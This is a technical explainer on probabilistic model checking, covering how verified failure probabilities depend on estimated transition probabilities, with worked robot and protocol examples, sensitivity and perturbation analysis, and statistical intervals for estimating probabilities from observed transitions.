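# Environment Models in Probabilistic Verification: How Results Depend on Transition Probabilities and How to Obtain Them

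## What a verified probability means and what it assumes

Probabilistic verification is a family of methods for calculating how likely a computer-controlled system is to behave as its designers require. It suits systems whose failures can't be ruled out, because messages get lost, components wear out and people step in front of robots, so engineers need to know how often things go wrong. In the main technique, probabilistic model checking, an engineer supplies a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, together with a precisely worded requirement. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability that the model meets the requirement. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the earliest work to the 1980s and give examples of what engineers check, such as that the probability of a server taking more than one second to respond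 is at most 0.02, or that a network is available at least 98% of the time in the long run. Their survey covers airbags, pacemakers, satellites and mobile robots.

Part of such a model, called the environment model, describes things that the system does not control, such as users, weather, hardware faults and other agents. In the earliest applications, the probabilities were easy to obtain. Researchers wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct, and the designer of such an algorithm knows the probabilities because the program itself makes the random choices. They are also known in the children's game that *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses to teach the method, where a die has six equally likely faces and the rules determine every number in the model. A wireless link or a hospital corridor has no such rules, so its probabilities have to come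 from another source.

### States, transitions and properties

A state describes everything the model records about the situation at one moment, such as "robot at the doorway, doorway blocked". The model moves from state to state in steps. A transition probability is the probability of moving from one state to another in one step, and the probabilities of all the moves out of a state add up to 1. A Markov chain consists of states and transition probabilities. Its next state depends only on the present one, not on how the model got there.

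A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds choices. Each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for what happens next. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) gives the example of a robot that moves about a grid of six locations. When the robot tries to go east from one of them, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that picks an action in every situation. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP behaves like a Markov chain. If no policy is fixed, the checker calculates the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could produce. Engineers look for the best policy when they want a controller, and the worst when they want assurance against an opponent or an unknown order of events.

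The property is the formal statement the checker tests. Many practical properties concern reachability, meaning whether the model ever enters a state with a certain label. In the usual notation, P<0.02 [F failed] means the probability of eventually reaching a state labelled "failed" is below 0.02.

### A failure probability worked out by hand

As an example, we can model a robot that carries parcels through a doorway where people sometimes stand. The model has four states, and its numbers are invented.

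| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| approach | delivered | 0.9 |
| approach | blocked | 0.1 |
| blocked | approach (the person moves away) | 0.6 |
| blocked | blocked (the robot waits) | 0.3 |
| blocked | failed (the robot gives up) | 0.1 |

"Delivered" and "failed" are final. The requirement is that the robot fails with probability below 0.02.

The probability of any particular route through the model is the product of the transition probabilities along it. The shortest route to failure goes from approach to blocked to failed, and has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But the robot may also wait once before giving up, or twice, or return to the doorway and find it blocked again, so there are infinitely many routes to add up. Equations avoid the endless sum. Write *a* for the probability of eventual failure starting from "approach", and *b* for the same probability starting from "blocked".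 Then

*a* = 0.1*b*

*b* = 0.6*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.1

Putting the first equation into the second gives 0.64*b* = 0.1, so *b* = 0.15625 and *a* = 0.015625. The robot fails in about 1.6% of deliveries, and the model satisfies the requirement.

Model checkers solve equations of this kind at a very different scale. The full version of the children's game has about 22,500 states, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with more than ten billion. For an MDP the equation gains one more operation. Parker (2025), in *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty*, writes the best achievable probability of reaching a target from a state *s* as

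p(s) = max over actions *a* of Σ δ(s,a)(s′) · p(s′),

where δ(s,a)(s′) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*, and p(s) = 1 if *s* is already a target. For failures one takes the minimum instead. Suppose the robot could also avoid the doorway by a detour that fails with probability 0.018. The best policy is then to use the doorway, at 0.0156, and the worst is to take the detour, at 0.018. Both are below 0.02, so the requirement holds whatever the robot chooses.

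### A theorem about the model

The figure 0.015625 follows from the table by arithmetic, and a model checker can even guarantee the numerical precision of its answer. For an actual robot, the result means that about 1.6% of deliveries fail if the doorway and the people in it behave according to the table. The RWTH Aachen lecture slides *Quest for correctness* state that all model-based verification is "only as good as the model of the system". A result therefore applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate in the respects that matter to the property.

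Which parts of a model are hardest to get right? Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties*, hold that engineers can typically make the structure match the real software, meaning the states and the possible moves between them, and that the probabilities are much more difficult. They assert the first half rather than argue for it, but their running example makes it plausible. It is a ten-state model of a web application handling a request. The designers know which servers exist and which server passes work to which, because they built the thing. Whether a request finds its file in the cache depends on what users happen to ask for, which the designers do not know and which may change over time. (The claim seems to me safest for software of this kind, and a good deal less safe for a robot among people.)

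Engineers usually take transition probabilities as point estimates, single numbers with no statement of their error, either from experts or by fitting the model to logs. Calinescu and colleagues object that the size of the errors is unknown and that verification compounds them in ways that are hard to predict, because the result is seldom a simple sum of the inputs. For example, one property of their web application is the share of requests that the system answers without using the web server or the file server. This share is the probability that a request is for static content multiplied by the probability that the cache answers such a request. In their illustrative log, 3,174 of 5,884 requests are for static content and the cache answers 187 of those, so the share is 0.539 × 0.059, or about 0.032. A relative error in either factor produces the same relative error in the product.

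In models with loops, the unknowns also appear in the denominator. If *p* is the probability that the robot finds its doorway blocked, its probability of failure is 0.1*p* / (0.7 − 0.6*p*). Doubling *p* from 0.1 to 0.2 more than doubles the failure probability, from 0.0156 to 0.0345, and the requirement no longer holds. A much smaller error can change which route is better. With *p* at 0.12, the doorway route fails with probability 0.0191, so the detour, at 0.018, becomes the better option. Parker warns that a policy that is optimal in the model can be sub-optimal in a world whose probabilities differ slightly.

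In one case study, Calinescu and colleagues had to choose the time between communication rounds in a wireless sensor network so that energy use stayed within two limits. One probability was unknown, and the standard estimate from 1,000 simulated observations was 0.794, close to the true value of 0.8. Treating this estimate as exact made any period from 6 to 20 seconds appear acceptable, but confidence intervals for the verified results supported only 8 to 14 seconds. A period of 18 seconds might still have met both limits, but an engineer would have had no statistical grounds for choosing it. More recently, *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) again identified the transition parameters as the part of the model on which results especially depend.

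### Missing events and hidden memory

An environment model can have wrong probabilities, but it can also lack a state or a transition. Suppose somebody occasionally locks the door, and the robot gives up in front of it in one approach out of a hundred. The table omits this transition, which amounts to giving it probability zero. Adding it, and lowering the probability of delivery from 0.9 to 0.89 so that the probabilities still sum to 1, raises the failure probability to 0.0266. More data would not reveal the omission if whoever counts the events records each one as one of the five listed transitions.

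The assumption that the next step depends only on the present state can also fail, even when the model includes every state. Suppose the doorway is blocked with probability 0.1 when the robot first arrives, but a robot that has just been blocked finds it blocked again half the time because it is lunch hour. The failure probability is then 0.025. The usual repair is to include the relevant history in the state, here by splitting "approach" into "first approach" and "approach after a blockage". Each split adds probabilities to estimate and leaves fewer observations for each, so modellers can make only a limited number of splits. The assumption also matters to the statistics, because Calinescu and colleagues use it in the proof of their central result to treat transitions out of different states as independent.

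### Chance in the world and ignorance of the odds

A transition probability of 0.1 expresses chance, or aleatoric uncertainty, about whether the doorway will be blocked or clear. Not knowing whether the right number is 0.1 or 0.2 is epistemic uncertainty, which a single probability does not express. Parker illustrates the difference with two coins, one fair and one that always lands the same way up, though you haven't been told which way. Before the first toss, you might bet on both coins alike. After one toss of each, you know how the second coin will always land, but you are no better at predicting the next toss of the fair coin.

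The same contrast appears in the robot's results. Suppose an engineer thinks 0.1 and 0.2 are equally likely. Averaging the two failure probabilities gives about 0.025, which is a reasonable figure for a bet on a single delivery. Over a thousand deliveries, however, the expected number of failures is either about 16 or about 34, depending on which value is true, not 25. Observing the doorway for longer would help the engineer estimate the true value, but it would not change how often people stand there.

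*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, 2023) mainly argues that an ordinary MDP handles chance well but lack of knowledge badly. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) gives a statistical reason: a precise probability estimated from data carries a risk of statistical error, but the model treats it as exact. One response is to replace the single number with a range, which turns the MDP into an interval MDP.

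### Leaving the probabilities out

A more radical response is to assign no probabilities to the environment. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, take this approach to robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft in which a separate program, the agent, makes the high-level decisions. The agent is written in a language that represents its beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly, so a model checker can inspect them. The researchers work out from the agent's program what information it can receive from outside, and the checker explores every combination of those inputs. If a sensor might or might not detect a survivor, for instance, the checker tests the property in both cases.

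In an unrestricted environment, the checker allows every sequence of inputs, so nothing needs to be estimated and hidden memory in the world does no harm. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) also argues that a detailed model of the real world contains many assumptions that users and even the modellers may not notice. Starting from an unrestricted environment forces the analyst to write down each assumption as a separate logical statement before using it.

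The method proves how the agent decides, given what it believes. In a search-and-rescue example, the researchers verified that if the robot believes it can leave an area, then it believes either that it has found a human or that the area is empty. The robot may be mistaken, since its sensors can miss a survivor under rubble. To conclude that the robot finds the human or the area really is empty, the analyst has to assume that the sensors detect people accurately and that the motors work. The researchers could not prove that a satellite always stays on its path, because something may push it off, but they could prove that whenever it believes it has left the path, it forms the intention to return. Failed proofs also exposed bugs, including one in which a new instruction arriving in the middle of a repair made the satellite try to move to two places at once.

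Fisher and colleagues separate the correctness of an agent's choices from the accuracy of its beliefs, and address only the correctness of its choices. They defend this narrower target by arguing that no model of the real world is ever exact, and that it matters whether a machine caused harm knowingly or through a false belief. They compare the machine to a human pilot, whom we judge by whether he made the safest decision he could with the information he had. That is a fair standard for a decision-maker, but someone deciding whether to put the machine into service also needs to know whether its beliefs are accurate.

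The method also cannot show how often things go well. If the delivery robot's model leaves it entirely open whether the doorway is blocked, and keeps the other numbers, the doorway may be clear on every approach, in which case the robot never fails, or blocked on every approach, in which case it is certain to fail eventually. The verified failure probability is then somewhere between 0 and 1, which rules nothing out, and the result is the same whether people block the doorway once a year or all day.

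An MDP can contain both open choices and probabilities, so modellers can mix the two approaches. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that in security analysis the open choices typically represent an attacker, whose behaviour nobody can sensibly treat as a frequency, while probabilities describe the random elements. Fisher and colleagues name uncertainty and probability as the foremost extension of their work. They would like to verify that an agent never chooses a course of action it believes is more likely to end badly than its other options. This property would concern only the agent's beliefs about the odds, so someone would still have to find out whether those beliefs are right.

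## Finding which probabilities the result depends on

An environment model can contain hundreds of transition probabilities, and estimating each one takes observation time or expert attention. The verified result usually depends heavily on a few of them and barely on many others, so it helps to identify the influential ones before collecting data. For the doorway robot, we could read the effect of an error in *p*, the probability of a blocked doorway, from the expression 0.1*p* / (0.7 − 0.6*p*).

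### The result as a formula

Parametric model checking produces such expressions automatically. The engineer leaves some transition probabilities as symbols, and the program returns the verified probability as a function of them. *Accelerating Parametric Probabilistic Verification* (2013) defines the task as finding a rational function (one polynomial divided by another) that gives the correct answer for all permitted values of the symbols.

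*FACT* (Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson, 2016), a paper on a tool that computes confidence intervals for verified results, gives a small example that we can solve by hand. A call to a software service succeeds with probability x₁ and times out with probability x₂ = 1 − x₁. After a timeout, the caller tries again with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives up. We want to find the probability that the call eventually fails.

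We can remove the timeout state by joining the moves into it to the moves out of it. A call then fails directly with probability 0.9x₂, returns to the start with probability 0.1x₂ and succeeds with probability x₁. Since it may return to the start any number of times before failing,

P(fail) = 0.9x₂ × (1 + 0.1x₂ + (0.1x₂)² + …) = 0.9x₂ / (1 − 0.1x₂).

Multiplying top and bottom by 10, and using x₁ + x₂ = 1, gives the form that the tool reports:

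P(fail) = 9x₂ / (10x₁ + 9x₂).

Removing states one at a time also works for larger chains. *Incremental Verification of Parametric and Reconfigurable Markov Chains* (2018) describes an early algorithm by Daws that treats the chain as a finite automaton with transitions labelled with numbers or variables. Later researchers used parametric model checking to repair models that violate a requirement and to study how well robot controllers tolerate sensor errors.

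The derivative of the formula shows how much a small error in an input changes the result. Here the formula simplifies to 9x₂ / (10 − x₂), and its derivative is 90 / (10 − x₂)², which lies between 0.9 and 1.11 for any probability x₂. Calinescu and colleagues suppose 3,747 observed successes and 125 timeouts, which put x₂ at about 0.032 and the failure probability at about 0.029. If x₂ were really 0.042, the failure probability would be 0.038. An error of 0.01 in x₂ therefore changes the failure probability by about 0.009, so the engineer needs to know x₂ about as accurately as the failure probability itself.

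Formulas for larger models can be unmanageable. According to *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026), the polynomials may have a very high degree even for Markov chains. A model with choices also needs several formulas, because the best action changes with the unknown probabilities. With the detour available, the delivery robot's lowest possible failure probability follows the doorway formula until *p* reaches about 0.114, and is 0.018 for larger *p*. For many models, finding the exact regions where each formula applies takes too much computation in practice, so the paper uses approximations with a PAC guarantee.

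### How repetition amplifies an error

Now take a counter that starts at 10. At each step it goes up by one with probability *p* and down by one otherwise, and it stops at 20, which counts as success, or at 0, which counts as failure. Write *h*(*k*) for the probability of success from position *k*. Then

*h*(*k*) = *p* · *h*(*k*+1) + (1 − *p*) · *h*(*k*−1).

Rearranging this shows that each increase, from *h*(*k*) to *h*(*k*+1), is *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p* times the increase before it. All twenty increases from position 0 to position 20 add up to 1, and the lower ten add up to *h*(10), so

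*h*(10) = 1 / (1 + *r*¹⁰).

| Probability of a step up | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.88 |

An input error of one percentage point here produces an output error of ten. According to the formula, the odds of success equal the odds of an upward step raised to the tenth power. If the counter starts at 100 and stops at 0 or 200, the exponent is 100, and moving *p* from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the probability of success from 0.50 to 0.98. It takes thousands of observed steps to tell those two values of *p* apart.

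The derivative of the result explains why the counter amplifies errors when the service does not. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) gives a general formula for this derivative. For a reachability probability, the effect of moving a little probability from one destination of a state to another, per unit moved, is the expected number of visits to that state multiplied by the difference between the results from the two destinations. A call enters the service's starting state about once, and a timeout leads to failure with probability 0.90 while a success never does, so the derivative is about 0.90. The fair counter takes 100 steps on average, and from every position the chance of success is 0.1 higher one step up than one step down, so the derivative is 100 × 0.1 = 10.

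A derivative describes the model only near the values where it is computed. When the requirement concerns a rare failure, the proportional change matters more than the absolute one. For example, the counter's derivative at *p* = 0.7 is only 0.01, but lowering *p* to 0.69 raises the failure probability from 0.00021 to 0.00034, an increase of 60%.

### Bounds on the accumulated error

The simulation lemma is a general result about wrong transition probabilities. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh published in 2002. The setting is an MDP with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is slightly less than 1. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of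 steps that matter and also the largest possible total reward.

Suppose the model has the right rewards but sends up to a fraction *e* of the probability to the wrong states at each step. By the original lemma, for any fixed policy, the predicted total reward is wrong by at most

γ*e* / (1 − γ)².

The horizon appears squared because a mistake can happen at any step and can affect all the rewards after it. The effect of an error in the rewards themselves grows only in proportion to the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this squared growth as the reason some researchers simulate fewer than about ten steps at a time in a learned model.

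Lobel and Parr show that the original bound is far too pessimistic over long horizons. Its usual proof lets a fraction *e* go astray at every step without limit, until more than all the probability has gone. They track instead how much of the two distributions over states still agrees, which is at least (1 − *e*)^*t* after *t* steps. Their replacement bound is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *e*)),

and they construct a pair of models that differ by exactly this amount, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. With *e* = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible reward is 100. The old bound on the error is 99, which is nearly worthless, and the new one is about 50.

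The argument about agreement also applies to verification. The probability of a failure within *t* steps can differ between two such models by at most 1 − (1 − *e*)^*t*, which for *e* = 0.01 is 0.10 after ten steps and 0.63 after a hundred. For controllers, Lobel and Parr show that a policy chosen as the best in the wrong model falls short of the true best by at most twice the bound.

A bound of this kind has to cover every model, including those in which each misdirected step is fatal. Perturbation analysis gives sharper figures for a particular model. In the method of Su and Rosenblum (2013), in *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems*, the checker returns the usual probability together with a condition number κ for each uncertain set of transition probabilities. If set *i* is wrong by a small total amount Δᵢ, the true result lies approximately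 within

*p* ± Σ κᵢΔᵢ,

where *p* is the original result.

Su and Rosenblum use the example of Zeroconf, a protocol in which a device joining a network picks an address at random and sends up to four probes to check whether another machine already has it. The probability *a* that the address is taken can be calculated from the number of addresses and machines. The probability *x* that a probe or its reply gets lost depends on noise and network load, so it has to be measured. An address collision happens if the address is taken and all four probes fail, which has a probability close to *a* · *x*⁴ when few addresses are in use. Su and Rosenblum set *x* to 0.25. Raising it by a tenth, to 0.275, makes a collision 46% more likely.

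The model gives each probe its own loss probability. Raising one of these by a tenth raises the result by a tenth, so adding the four effects predicts an increase of 40%. The remaining six percentage points come from the errors multiplying one another, which a linear bound leaves out. Su, Feng and colleagues therefore also derive quadratic bounds, which include the products of pairs of errors, in *Asymptotic Perturbation Bounds for Probabilistic Model Checking with Empirically Determined Probability Parameters*.

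They also run the analysis backwards to find how accurate the inputs must be to keep the result within a chosen range. For the doorway robot, the failure probability is 0.0156 and the limit is 0.02, leaving a margin of 0.0044. The derivative with respect to *p* is 0.171, so *p* can rise by about 0.0044 / 0.171 = 0.026 before the requirement fails. The exact formula gives almost the same limit, *p* = 0.125. An engineer then knows how precisely to measure *p* and can decide whether that is practical.

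For long-run properties, such as the share of time a network is available, mathematicians have proposed several condition numbers that each cover a whole chain. *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (2016) gives an example in which the resulting error bound becomes larger than any possible error as the number of states grows.

### Why a small probability is not zero

A server that crashes with probability one in a million each second, and otherwise keeps running, will eventually crash with probability 1. If a modeller rounds the one in a million down to zero, the probability of an eventual crash becomes 0. The same happens with any nonzero crash probability per second, however small.

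*Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) proves that, for a broad class of games with chance moves, small changes in the probabilities cause only small changes in the result, as long as the set of possible transitions stays the same. If that set changes, small changes in the probabilities can cause large changes in the result, even in plain Markov chains.

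The jump is not always from 0 to 1. Suppose the modeller of the doorway robot uses very short time steps, so that a person in the doorway moves away with probability 0.002 per step and the robot gives up with probability 0.001. A robot that finds the doorway blocked then fails with probability 0.36. This figure depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two small probabilities. If the modeller rounds both to zero, the robot waits forever and never fails. Rounding only the giving-up probability to zero also prevents failure, while rounding only the moving-away probability to zero makes failure certain once the robot is blocked.

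Adding a deadline to the property removes the discontinuity. The server crashes within a day with probability about 0.08, and this falls smoothly to zero as the probability of the crash transition does. If a requirement covers a mission or a year of service, stating that period in the property makes the result much less sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities.

Sensitivity methods generally avoid the problem by not varying probabilities that are zero. Su, Feng and colleagues allow changes only to probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and Badings and colleagues assume that no transition can vanish. A transition that the modeller forgot will therefore never appear in the ranking, however much it affects the result. If someone thinks of the missing event, the rule of visits and differences can estimate its effect. The robot approaches its doorway 1.09 times per delivery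 on average, so a missing transition from there straight to failure has a sensitivity of 1.09, more than six times that of *p*. If the door is locked on one approach in a hundred, the failure probability should rise by about 0.011, as it did in the earlier calculation. This estimate is safe in this model because the robot is certain to eventually succeed or fail.

### Ranking the unknowns

An engineer may already know a probability well, so a high derivative alone is not enough reason to collect more data on it. Badings and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle that delivers a package across a grid with five types of terrain, each with its own probability that the vehicle slips and fails to move. When these probabilities are estimated from 12 to 60 trials per terrain, the model predicts an average journey of 25.51 steps, but the true average is 21.62.

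The slipping probability on the fourth terrain has the highest derivative, 22.96, compared with 16.00 for the first. The third has a derivative of zero because the route never crosses it, so the error in its estimate (0.63, when the true value is 0.45) doesn't affect the journey time. To account for what is already known, Badings and colleagues replace each estimate with an interval that narrows as trials accumulate. This gives a parametric robust Markov chain, a model in which each probability has a range and the limits of the ranges depend on variables, in this case the numbers of trials. They calculate that one more trial would lower the upper bound on the journey time by 2.74 steps for the first terrain, which has had only 12 trials, and by 0.07 for the fourth, which has had 60.

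The true values confirm the choice. The slipping probability on the first terrain was 0.25, but the estimate was 0.50. The published numbers fit a route with four cells of this terrain, each taking 1/(1 − slipping probability) steps on average. On such a route, correcting this one estimate removes about 2.7 of the 3.9 excess steps.

The method works on large models. For a grid with 80,000 states and 1,000 unknown slipping probabilities, Badings and colleagues needed about ten minutes to compute all the derivatives of the ordinary parametric chain, but only 49 seconds to find the largest one. When the probabilities are given as ranges, the derivative sometimes does not exist, because the worst case can switch abruptly from one corner of the permitted range to another. *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) presents the same kind of sensitivity analysis as a way to learn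 a model from fewer samples.

For a small model, an engineer can do something similar with a table. The engineer calculates the derivative for each unknown, multiplies it by the largest error that seems plausible, and ranks the unknowns by the product. The doorway robot has three unknowns, and the plausible errors below are invented.

| Unknown | Estimate | Derivative | Plausible error | Product |
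|---|---|---|---|---|
| doorway is blocked | 0.10 | 0.171 | 0.01 | 0.0017 |
| person moves away | 0.60 | −0.022 | 0.15 | 0.0033 |
| robot gives up | 0.10 | 0.132 | 0.01 | 0.0013 |

(A change in either of the lower two is offset by an opposite change in the probability of waiting.) The probability that a person moves away has by far the smallest derivative, but it is so poorly known that it ranks first. The engineer should start by timing the people in the doorway, then recalculate, because the derivatives change with the estimates.

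The ranking considers one error at a time. If each unknown in turn takes its least favourable plausible value while the others keep their estimated values, the failure probability is 0.0174, 0.0198 or 0.0169, all within the robot's limit of 0.02. If all three take their least favourable plausible values together, it is 0.0237 and the requirement fails. This may be too pessimistic, because independent measurement errors will seldom all be unfavourable at once. But errors often have a common cause. If the engineer collected the data on quiet mornings, the doorway is probably blocked more often than estimated, and people probably stand in it for longer too.

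Backup systems are a worse case for the method. Suppose a plant fails only if two pumps fail independently, each with an estimated probability of 0.001. The derivative for each pump is then 0.001, so both will rank near the bottom. If the true value for one pump is 0.1, the plant's failure probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand. If the same mistake affects both pumps, it rises to one in a hundred.

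Chen, Feng and colleagues show in *Perturbation Analysis in Verification of Discrete-Time Markov Chains* that the difficulty of calculating the worst combination exactly depends on how the engineer limits the errors. With a separate limit for each transition, or for the transitions out of each state, an efficient algorithm exists. With one limit on the total error across the model, the problem is at least as hard as a problem about sums of square roots whose difficulty has been an open question since 1976. For a model with a few important unknowns, a quick substitute is to run the checker again with all of them at the unfavourable ends of their ranges, provided that the result only rises or only falls as each unknown increases.

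## Estimating probabilities from observed transitions

An engineer who knows which probabilities matter can estimate them by watching the system and counting transitions. The engineer first defines the states and the length of a time step, and writes down a rule for deciding which state the robot is in. The log then has one row per step, containing the state, the action if there was a choice, and the next state. It should include steps in which the state doesn't change, because staying in "blocked" is also a transition. An extra outcome called "other" covers events that the model omits, such as the locked door.

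The engineer estimates a transition probability by dividing the number of times the transition occurred by the number of times the robot took the same action in the same starting state. Suppose a log covers 1,024 deliveries by the doorway robot, with these invented counts.

| From | Observations | To | Count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approach | 1,120 | delivered | 1,008 | 0.9 |
| | | blocked | 112 | 0.1 |
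| blocked | 160 | approach | 96 | 0.6 |
| | | blocked | 48 | 0.3 |
| | | failed | 16 | 0.1 |

The robot made more approaches than deliveries because the person moved away 96 times and the robot tried the doorway again each time. The estimates match the original table exactly, which real data would hardly ever do. Another 1,024 deliveries would give different counts, so each estimate needs an interval. A method for computing 95% intervals should produce an interval that contains the true value in at least 95% of repetitions. The actual percentage is the method's coverage.

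### Intervals for one probability

The simplest interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of *n* independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. If δ is the permitted probability of error (0.05 for a 95% interval), the interval is

estimate ± √( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* ).

The width depends only on *n* and δ, so the engineer needs ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) observations to reach a margin of ±ε. Halving the margin quadruples this number. For ±0.01 at 95% confidence, it is 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 observations. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the same figure.

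The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the count. Its lower limit is the probability at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many events as the log contains, and its upper limit is the probability at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at most that many. Statisticians call the method exact because its coverage is at least 95% for every true value and sample size. Coverage is often higher than 95% because counts are whole numbers. The interval is widest when the event happens half the time, and even then 9,701 observations are enough for ±0.01, according to Budde and colleagues. For a probability near 0.1, about 3,600 are enough.

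The Wilson interval is approximate because it treats the observed frequency as normally distributed. It contains every *p* for which that frequency lies within 1.96 standard deviations of *p*, where the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Without correction, its coverage is 95% only when averaged over all possible values of *p*, so it is lower for some values. A continuity correction widens the interval slightly to allow for whole-number counts. Budde and colleagues report that even the corrected interval's coverage can fall below the stated confidence level when that level is high and the true probability is close to 0 or 1. These conditions are common in verification because failures are rare and many intervals have to be correct at once.

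The Wald interval, the one in most textbooks, is much worse. It is estimate ± 1.96 √(estimate × (1 − estimate)/*n*). If the true probability is 0.01 and the engineer makes 50 observations, there is a 61% chance of seeing no event. The estimate and the margin are then both 0, so the interval contains only 0 and misses the true probability. Its coverage in this case is therefore below 40%.

For the doorway log, the better intervals look like this at 95%:

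| Probability | Estimate | Hoeffding | Corrected Wilson and Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| doorway is blocked | 112 / 1,120 | 0.06 to 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| person moves away | 96 / 160 | 0.49 to 0.71 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| robot gives up | 16 / 160 | 0 to 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.16 |

The corrected Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals agree to two decimal places, so the guarantee of Clopper-Pearson adds almost no width here. The Hoeffding interval is about 1.4 times as wide for the middle row and more than twice as wide for the first. Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper-Pearson and advise against Hoeffding for estimating probabilities.

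The log also changes how the unknown probabilities rank by their possible effect on the failure probability. The probability of giving up could be 0.057 higher than its estimate. The derivative of the failure probability with respect to it is 0.132, so the failure probability could rise by 0.0075, which is more than the robot's margin of 0.0044. The probability that the person moves away now contributes less than 0.002. The next round of observation should therefore concentrate on how blockages end.

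Clopper-Pearson needs fewer observations for a rare event, but the engineer does not know beforehand how rare it is. Budde and colleagues describe a two-step plan for using fewer observations in such cases. The engineer first uses part of the permitted error to compute a rough interval from an initial batch of observations, then calculates how many observations the least favourable value in that interval would require and collects that number.

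### Several successors and many states

The intervals for the three probabilities out of "blocked" must all contain the true values. If each is a 95% interval, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 15%, because the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities (the union bound). The standard remedy is to divide δ by the number of intervals. Three 98.3% intervals give 95% confidence that all three are correct. With only two successors, one interval is enough because the two probabilities add up to 1, so the interval for one determines the interval for the other.

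Another approach limits the total error, meaning the sum of the absolute errors over all successors. The usual tool for this is the Weissman bound. Yin and Du (2026), in *GLOVE*, use a version of it to decide how often a language-model agent should repeat an action before trusting its record of what the action does. With *K* possible outcomes, the number of observations that keeps the total error below ε is

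2(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

For four successors, a total error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is 2 × (2.773 + 2.996) / 0.0025, or about 4,600 observations for each state and action. A total error of 0.05 means that the estimate assigns at most 0.025 of the probability to the wrong successors, because misplaced probability adds to the total twice, as an excess at one successor and a shortfall at another. The engineer can use this 0.025 directly as *e* in the simulation lemma's bounds.

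Separate intervals are a poor way to reach the same target. To keep the total error below 0.05, each of the four probabilities has to be accurate to ±0.0125, which takes about 16,200 observations with Hoeffding's inequality. If the engineer only needs each probability to within 0.025, four Clopper-Pearson intervals take about 2,500 observations, and the Weissman bound offers no advantage. The choice depends on whether the next calculation uses the separate ranges or the total error.

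A whole model may need thousands of intervals. A hundred independent 95% intervals are all correct with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the permitted error probability δ must be divided among all the intervals. The number of observations needed per interval grows slowly as δ is divided, because it depends on the logarithm of 1/δ. With Hoeffding's inequality and a margin of ±0.01, a single 95% interval takes 18,445 observations, and each of 1,000 intervals that are jointly correct with 95% probability takes about 53,000, slightly less than three times as many.

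Rarely visited states take far more deliveries to observe often enough. The doorway robot enters "blocked" 0.156 times per delivery on average, so 18,445 observations of that state take about 118,000 deliveries. A state that occurs once in 10,000 deliveries would take about 184 million. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish experiments that can start in any state from those that must start in the initial state and reach the others by chance. The first kind needs much less sampling, but they consider the second more realistic. An engineer can start the robot in "blocked" by asking a colleague to stand in the doorway, but a colleague who knows about the experiment may not move away as a visitor would.

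The same margin of error is seldom necessary for every state, because the effect of an error on the result is proportional to the expected number of visits to the state. If a state receives *v* visits per run, then *m* runs give *vm* observations and an error of roughly 1/√(*vm*), which changes the result by an amount proportional to *v*/√(*vm*) = √(*v*/*m*). A state visited a hundred times less often thus contributes about a tenth as much error, provided that its successors differ equally in their consequences. Collecting data until every interval has the same width is therefore wasteful, except when a rare state has a catastrophic successor and the requirement concerns rare catastrophes.

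### Using the structure to save observations

Some probabilities need no interval. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2025), in *What are the odds?*, look for them in statistical model checking, which draws conclusions about a system from sampled behaviour. Earlier work usually applied Hoeffding's inequality to every transition and gave each an equal share of the permitted error. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the Clopper-Pearson or corrected Wilson interval reduced the number of samples by a factor of about 1.3 on average. The factor for a single 95% interval is about 1.9, but it shrinks as the confidence rises, and every transition in a large model needs a very high confidence.

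The larger savings came from the graph of states and transitions. If success is certain or impossible from a state, the transition probabilities there don't matter. The same is true inside a set of states where the controller can get from any state to any other with certainty, because only the ways out of the set matter. Where the process passes through several states in a fixed order, the engineer can estimate the probability of the whole passage instead of each step.

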